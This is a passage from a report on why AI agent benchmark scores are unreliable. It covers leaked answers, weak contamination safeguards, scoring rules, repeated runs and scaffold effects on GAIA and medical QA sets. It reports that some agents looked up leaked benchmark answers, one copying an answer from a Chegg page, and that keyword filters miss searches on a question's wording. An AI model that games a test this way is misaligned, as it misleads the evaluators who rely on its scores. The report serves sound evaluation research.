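| Question context | A page with the question's wording or the passage behind it, but no answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
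| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Asking a language model to judge |

In one example, an agent opened a page on the study site Chegg that contained the exam question it was working on. It abandoned its own reasoning and gave the answer on the page.

They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The last column below leaves out every question for which the agent found an explicit answer, and follows from the paper's counts:

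| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score on all questions | Score where no suspicious address appeared | Score without the leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3 | 90.2 | 84.7 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| HLE, medical part | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8 | 20.8 | 23.3 |
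| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6 | 37.6 | 40.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the score on all HLE questions and the score on those without a suspicious web address. The same comparison gives 3.0 points for MedXpertQA, 1.8 for Medbullets and 0.6 for MMLU, but is negative for MedQA and MedMCQA. A suspicious address is weak evidence that an agent benefited from contamination, and the HLE gap comes from about six questions.

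Excluding only the questions with leaked answers gives an estimated score inflation of 2.6 points on MedMCQA, 1.5 on HLE (three questions) and less than half a point on the other benchmarks. The estimates assume that the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest. The effect on MedMCQA is small because the agent got about 85% of the other questions right, which left little to gain. An agent that scored 40% on the other questions would gain about 13 points from the same leaks.

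Contamination also varies between agents. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no such pages for MedQA but did for 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, a benchmark based on PubMed articles. Limiting an agent to trusted sources doesn't prevent contamination when the benchmark came from those sources.

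None of the six benchmarks is covered in this report, and medical exam questions are unusually common online. The Wikipedia benchmarks are safer when the agent searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which contains articles but no test files. The middle level also fits them badly, because HotpotQA requires a system to find the passage behind the question. Explicit answers are a risk mainly for tests that use the live web, such as GAIA and Bamboogle with Google.

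### Why GAIA's public answers are exposed

Anyone can copy GAIA's public answers. The maintainers of its leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, hold the hidden ones, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (February 2025) described GAIA's answers as "widely leaked online", without distinguishing between the public and hidden ones. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* lists known sources of the answers, including the dataset's own pages, the GAIA paper, a file from another web-agent project and a file from an online course about agents.

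GAIA's questions also appear elsewhere. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), for example, lists 27 Level 1 questions in an appendix. An agent that searches for a question's exact words can find such a page, which is harmless by itself but may lead the agent to a copy with answers.

Teams get the hidden questions without the answers, so there is no official answer file to copy. This makes leaks less likely, but anyone who solves a question could still post its answer.

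Most papers use the public questions anyway. *Agent KB* (2025), which reuses experience from one kind of task on another, does so because earlier work did and because its method needs known answers to measure and improve its results. But a team that checks every change against the same 165 answers will gradually fit its system to them, even if no agent finds a leaked answer.

*JoyAgent-JDGenie* reports a score eight points higher on the public questions than on the hidden ones. The mix of levels doesn't explain the gap, since Level 1 makes up 32% of the public questions and 31% of the hidden ones, and Level 3 makes up 16% of both. Leaked answers or tuning to the public questions could explain it, but so could chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points.

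### What the safeguards miss

The simplest safeguard is a keyword filter. *MCP-Flow* removes the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from its agents' search queries. This stops agents from searching for the benchmark by name, but they can still find a copy by searching for a question's wording.

Blocking a website keeps an agent from reading leaked answers there, even if its query wasn't looking for them. OpenAI blocked several sites before testing its agent on GAIA, and CustomGPT.ai says it blocked GAIA's own datasets. A block list covers only the copies of the answers that its makers know about, and it needs updating as new ones appear. OpenAI didn't name the sites it blocked, so other teams can't reuse or check the list.

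A third option is to examine the logs after the test. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, the company Leni searched the logs of 803 GAIA runs for addresses of known copies. It found them in 25 runs, covering 12 questions. Nearly all were in search results, not on pages the agent had opened. Seven of the 25 runs counted toward Leni's score of 75.2%, and all seven were correct. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 70.9%.

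Answering seven out of seven questions correctly is weak evidence of cheating, because a system with 75% accuracy would do so about 13% of the time. The audit could also have missed leaks. Search results usually show a few lines of each page, so an agent can read an answer without opening the page, and a search for known addresses won't find copies at other addresses.

Reading agents' logs can reveal behavior that nobody thought to look for. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, and used a language model to help inspect the logs of four. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. The scaffold for a customer-service benchmark had also leaked test data, which no filter on web searches would have caught. They didn't inspect the logs for GAIA, so their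 results don't show how often such problems occur on that benchmark.

Other checks look for test questions in the training data. *WebAggregator* (2025) compared its training questions with GAIA's in 100,000 randomly chosen pairs and found negligible overlap, but random pairs are a weak test for copies. With 10,000 training questions and all 466 GAIA questions, there would be 4.66 million possible pairs, and a sample of 100,000 would miss a single copied question 98% of the time. Comparing each GAIA question with its most similar training question would be far more likely to catch it.

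Leni checked 30,104 messages from its users, a source of its training data, for long runs of words that also appear in its test questions. Four messages matched, and two of those were copies of GAIA questions. Leni traced all four to staff who had typed benchmark questions into the product, and says it excludes staff accounts from training. It can't check what the developers of its underlying models trained on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that benchmark contamination worsened sharply within a month and now reaches base models, which are trained only to continue text.

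Wang and colleagues recommend having all agents search the same closed collection of documents, publishing full search records, and controlling access to test questions. A closed collection would keep out leaked answers, but it wouldn't show whether an agent can handle the live web. Fresh questions avoid that trade-off for a while. LiveBrowseComp's questions are already public on Hugging Face, though, so later models may learn both the facts and the answers.

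## How much do scoring rules, repeated runs and agent software move a score?

Even without leaked answers, an agent's scores on the same benchmark can vary widely. On one leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 solved 30.3% of GAIA's 165 public questions in one setup and 64.8% in another. Researchers also choose how to mark answers and which runs to count, and these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing methods.

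### Marking the same answers in different ways

On the same 500 HotpotQA answers, Zarrinkia and colleagues' judge-assisted score was 21 points above exact match and 10 above F1. Such a gap can distort comparisons, because systems differ in how they phrase right answers. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of the answers from each of two systems. If one system words 10% of its right answers differently from the reference and the other 30%, exact match scores them 63 and 49, a 14-point difference due entirely to wording. Search-R1 is trained with exact match as its reward, so part of its lead over untrained models may also come from wording.

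Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, measured how much the marking rule matters by taking saved outputs from public benchmarks and marking them again under other rules. No model ran a second time, so the rule explains any change:

| Benchmark | Task | What changed | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and GPQA | Short programs; science questions | How the software extracts and tests the answer | 0.6 and 1.0 |
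| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Whether a missing fix counts as a failure | 2.3 of a 15.6-point gap |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | String rules or a language-model judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | Checking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | What counts as a pass | 20.9 |

None of the five benchmarks in this report is on the list. The largest effect is on MLE-Bench, where 34.2% of entries beat the median competitor but only 13.3% would have won a gold medal. It is also the least surprising, because those are different achievements. The τ-bench result is more troubling, because both rules are meant to show whether the agent did its job, and switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

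BrowseComp is the most similar to GAIA and the Wikipedia benchmarks because it also asks for short answers. Four grading methods gave different results on 274 of 5,064 saved BrowseComp answers (5.4%). In 26 cases, a judge failed an answer that matched the reference exactly. Judges therefore make mistakes too, though far fewer than exact match makes on HotpotQA.

Automatic marking can also be wrong by a wide margin on longer tasks. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The score rose to 95.5% after the researchers checked the answers by hand.

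### Questions with no answer

A scoring program also needs a rule for runs that crash, time out or end without an answer. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 popular projects for testing and training agents and found that none shows the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most drop at least some failures without a visible count.

In the table's SWE-bench row, two systems built on the same version of GPT-4o were 15.6 points apart. The weaker one submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the stronger one submitted nothing for 4. The gap shrinks to 13.3 points if only submitted fixes count.

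Search agents can leave many more questions unanswered. In the SimpleWikiSearch tests, Qwen3.5-9B submitted no answer to 26.7% of MuSiQue questions. If it answered 30% of all the questions correctly, a scoring program that dropped the unanswered ones would give it 41%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where it left 3.2% unanswered, dropping them would raise the same 30% by about one point.

A judge's failures cause the same problem. If promptfoo, one of the programs Masters and colleagues examined, can't read the judge's reply, it gives the answer zero, while OpenAI's program for SimpleQA marks the answer "not attempted". One of the SimpleQA program's scores counts only attempted questions, so it leaves out these answers.

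### One run, the average run and the best run

An agent can give different answers when it tries the same question again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this changes the total score. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

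The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. Qwen3-32B in one scaffold averaged 23.9%, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, the standard deviation was still 1.0 to 1.8 points. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a word, and the runs usually diverge within the first few percent of their text.

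These are coding tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to question answering, but scores should still vary more between runs on smaller sets. If each question were as unpredictable as each coding task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become 2.6 points on GAIA's 165 public questions and 3.0 on Bamboogle's 125. This variation occurs even when the same questions are rerun, so it is separate from the sampling error of a small set.

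Averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation to about a third. Some papers instead count a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds, which measures something else. Suppose researchers run an agent $m$ times on each of $N$ questions, and it solves question $i$ in $c_i$ of those runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and the chance that all $k$ do, as

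$$\text{any of } k = 1-\frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i}\binom{m-c_i}{k}, \qquad \text{all } k = \frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i}\binom{c_i}{k}.$$

A team can also submit the answer that most of its runs agree on. The table shows what one question adds to the score under each rule, with ten runs and $k=5$. The last column assumes that the right answer needs at least three of the five votes:

| Runs that solve the question | Average run | Any of five | All five | Majority vote of five |
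|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Voting helps on questions the agent usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. It can do better than the table suggests when the wrong answers all differ, because two matching right answers are then enough to win. A user could vote in practice, since voting doesn't require knowing the answer. A user could achieve an "any of five" score only with some way to recognize the right answer among the five.

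The way repeated runs are counted makes a large difference on real tasks too. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. The figures for the stronger Devstral-2 were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. A paper that gave its own system five tries at each task and a rival only one could report a gain of 13 to 19 points even if the two systems were equally good.

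### Repeated runs on GAIA

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on GAIA's public questions, all in the same scaffold. If a model solves question $t$ in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs, its outcome consistency over $T$ questions is

$$C = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

A question adds 1 to the sum if the model always solves it or always fails it, 0.36 if the model solves it in four of five runs, and 0.04 if the model solves it in three. Consistency was low for every model. Across two years of releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability on GAIA barely improved.

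Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation for some of this is that the formula scores a model as perfectly consistent on a question it fails every time.

Total scores can hide changes in which questions an agent gets right. The company Leni ran its agent on all 53 Level 1 questions four times and got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right. According to *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, even the two most similar runs had different results on five questions.

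The same paper explains how Leni came to publish a GAIA score of 77.6%, or 128 of 165 questions, that it later withdrew. The company marked all its saved runs again with GAIA's official scorer and found that the old total had used a different rule for each level:

| Level | Questions | Right in the old total | How the company chose the runs | Right under one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 47 | Best of three | 44 |
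| 2 | 86 | 65 | Single attempt | 65 |
| 3 | 26 | 16 | Drawn from more than one round of testing | 15 |
| All | 165 | 128 (77.6%) | | 124 (75.2%) |

The new rule takes the last completed attempt at each question with the final version of the system. Counting a question as solved if any run succeeded gives 137 questions, or 83.0%. The corrected score differs from the first claim by four questions, which was enough to change the company's rank. The paper puts a rival agent, Genspark, near 75.4%, below the old score and just above the new one. The gap between the two agents is far too small to show which is better.

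The corrected rule is still slightly lenient, because a crashed attempt doesn't count against the agent if a later one finished. The company published the full record of its runs, including the bad ones, so others can apply a stricter rule.

### One model in two scaffolds

The leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues run at Princeton tests models on GAIA in two scaffolds. One is Open Deep Research, a web-research agent from Hugging Face, and the other is the team's own HAL Generalist, which uses the same general tools on every benchmark. The table uses scores and costs from *GAIA Benchmark* and from the leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*. "High" and "Low" are settings for how much a model reasons before it acts:

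| Model and setting | HAL Generalist | Cost | Open Deep Research | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 68.5% | $562 | 25.5% | $1,474 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 64.2% | $122 | 35.8% | $114 |
| o4-mini Low | 58.2% | $73 | 47.9% | $81 |
| o4-mini High | 54.5% | $59 | 55.8% | $185 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | $5 | 28.5% | $13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | $273 | 57.6% | $1,686 |

The scaffold changes the score by 43 points for Claude Opus 4.1 High and by about one point for o4-mini High. HAL Generalist scores higher than Open Deep Research in four of the six rows, but a test using only Claude Opus 4 without the High setting would have shown Open Deep Research well ahead.

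Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in HAL Generalist on the High setting, 34 points higher than without it. That setting allows 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which seems too little to explain the gain. In Kapoor and colleagues' wider tests, more reasoning gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons. A software fault in the weaker run seems at least as likely to explain the gap, but the leaderboard has only one run per entry, so this can't be checked against a second run.

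Errors in a scaffold can look like a model's failure. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but one scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models followed those instructions and lost points for declining to answer. In the logs the researchers studied from three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in about 40% of failed tasks.

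A scaffold made for the task beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs, though the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24. GAIA mixes many kinds of task, which may be why a general scaffold does well there.

At one point the top two GAIA entries were Claude Opus 4 High at 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet High at 64.2%, both using the HAL Generalist agent. Opus answered one more question correctly, 107 to 106, but its run cost $666 compared with $122 for Sonnet. Sonnet also solved more of the hardest questions, 15 of 26 compared with Opus's 11.

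Princeton University has since published higher scores, also using the HAL Generalist agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads with 74.5% for $178, and the same model on the High setting is second with 70.9% for $180. Claude Opus 4.1 High is third with 68.5%, at three times the cost. The first two entries are six questions apart and had one run each, so the difference could easily be chance. The list doesn't include models released in 2026 because the team has stopped adding new ones while it works on measuring reliability.

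The wording of a question also affects scores. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question the way a hurried user might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes, and many models' scores fell. Making a fifth of tool calls fail lowered scores much less. Some of the fall may come from rewrites that lost information, since blurring a detail in a GAIA question can change the right answer. In one of their examples, "the capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located" became "the capital city where eiffel tower is".

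### Scores on part of GAIA

Many papers on search agents use only the 103 public GAIA questions that come without an attached file. Wan and colleagues did this because their agents could search and read web pages but could not open spreadsheets or audio files. This subset is fair for comparing such agents with each other, but scores on it can't be compared with scores on all 165 public questions.

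Suppose an agent solves 60 of the 103 questions, or 58.3%. Its score on the full set could be anything from 36.4%, if it failed all 62 missing questions, to 73.9%, if it solved them all. An agent that can only search would be near the bottom of that range. For an agent with good tools for files and images, the missing questions might even be easier.

Scores on the smaller set are also noisier. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is 9.7 points on 103 questions and 7.6 on 165. Some questions without an attached file still need more than text. To answer the one about the two astronauts, for example, the agent has to look at a photograph on NASA's website.

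Removing faulty questions creates another subset, so a score on the 147 questions that *GAIA-Verified* kept is not comparable with earlier scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model they compared was more accurate on the 26 tasks left in the airline part of τ-bench after an audit had found errors in the other 24. The ranking on a cleaned set may be more trustworthy, but comparing older systems with newer ones requires rerunning the older ones on that set.

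### An audit of GAIA and nine other benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten of them, including GAIA. The checklist covers whether an agent can solve a task only if it has the skill the task is meant to test, whether the scoring recognizes success correctly, and what the makers report about the benchmark's limits. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on the tasks, seven on the scoring, and all ten on the reporting. For eight, the makers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

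Under the reporting part, makers should measure how much known flaws affect scores and give the statistical significance of results. GAIA's makers warned that their questions would decay, but readers had no estimate of how many points this took off scores until *GAIA-Verified*, three years later.

The checklist also recommends that makers freeze the test environment when they publish a benchmark and avoid relying on websites that keep changing. GAIA can't meet this because finding things on the live web is part of what it tests. Zhu and colleagues found that in OSWorld, another benchmark, which has agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser no longer worked because sites had changed. This lowered a leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

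GAIA follows some of the checklist's scoring advice. Its prompt states the answer format, and most of its answers are hard to guess. The checklist counts an answer that ignores a stated format as a real failure. By that standard, *MCP-Flow* was too lenient in accepting "INT. THE CASTLE - DAY" if the question asked only for the location.
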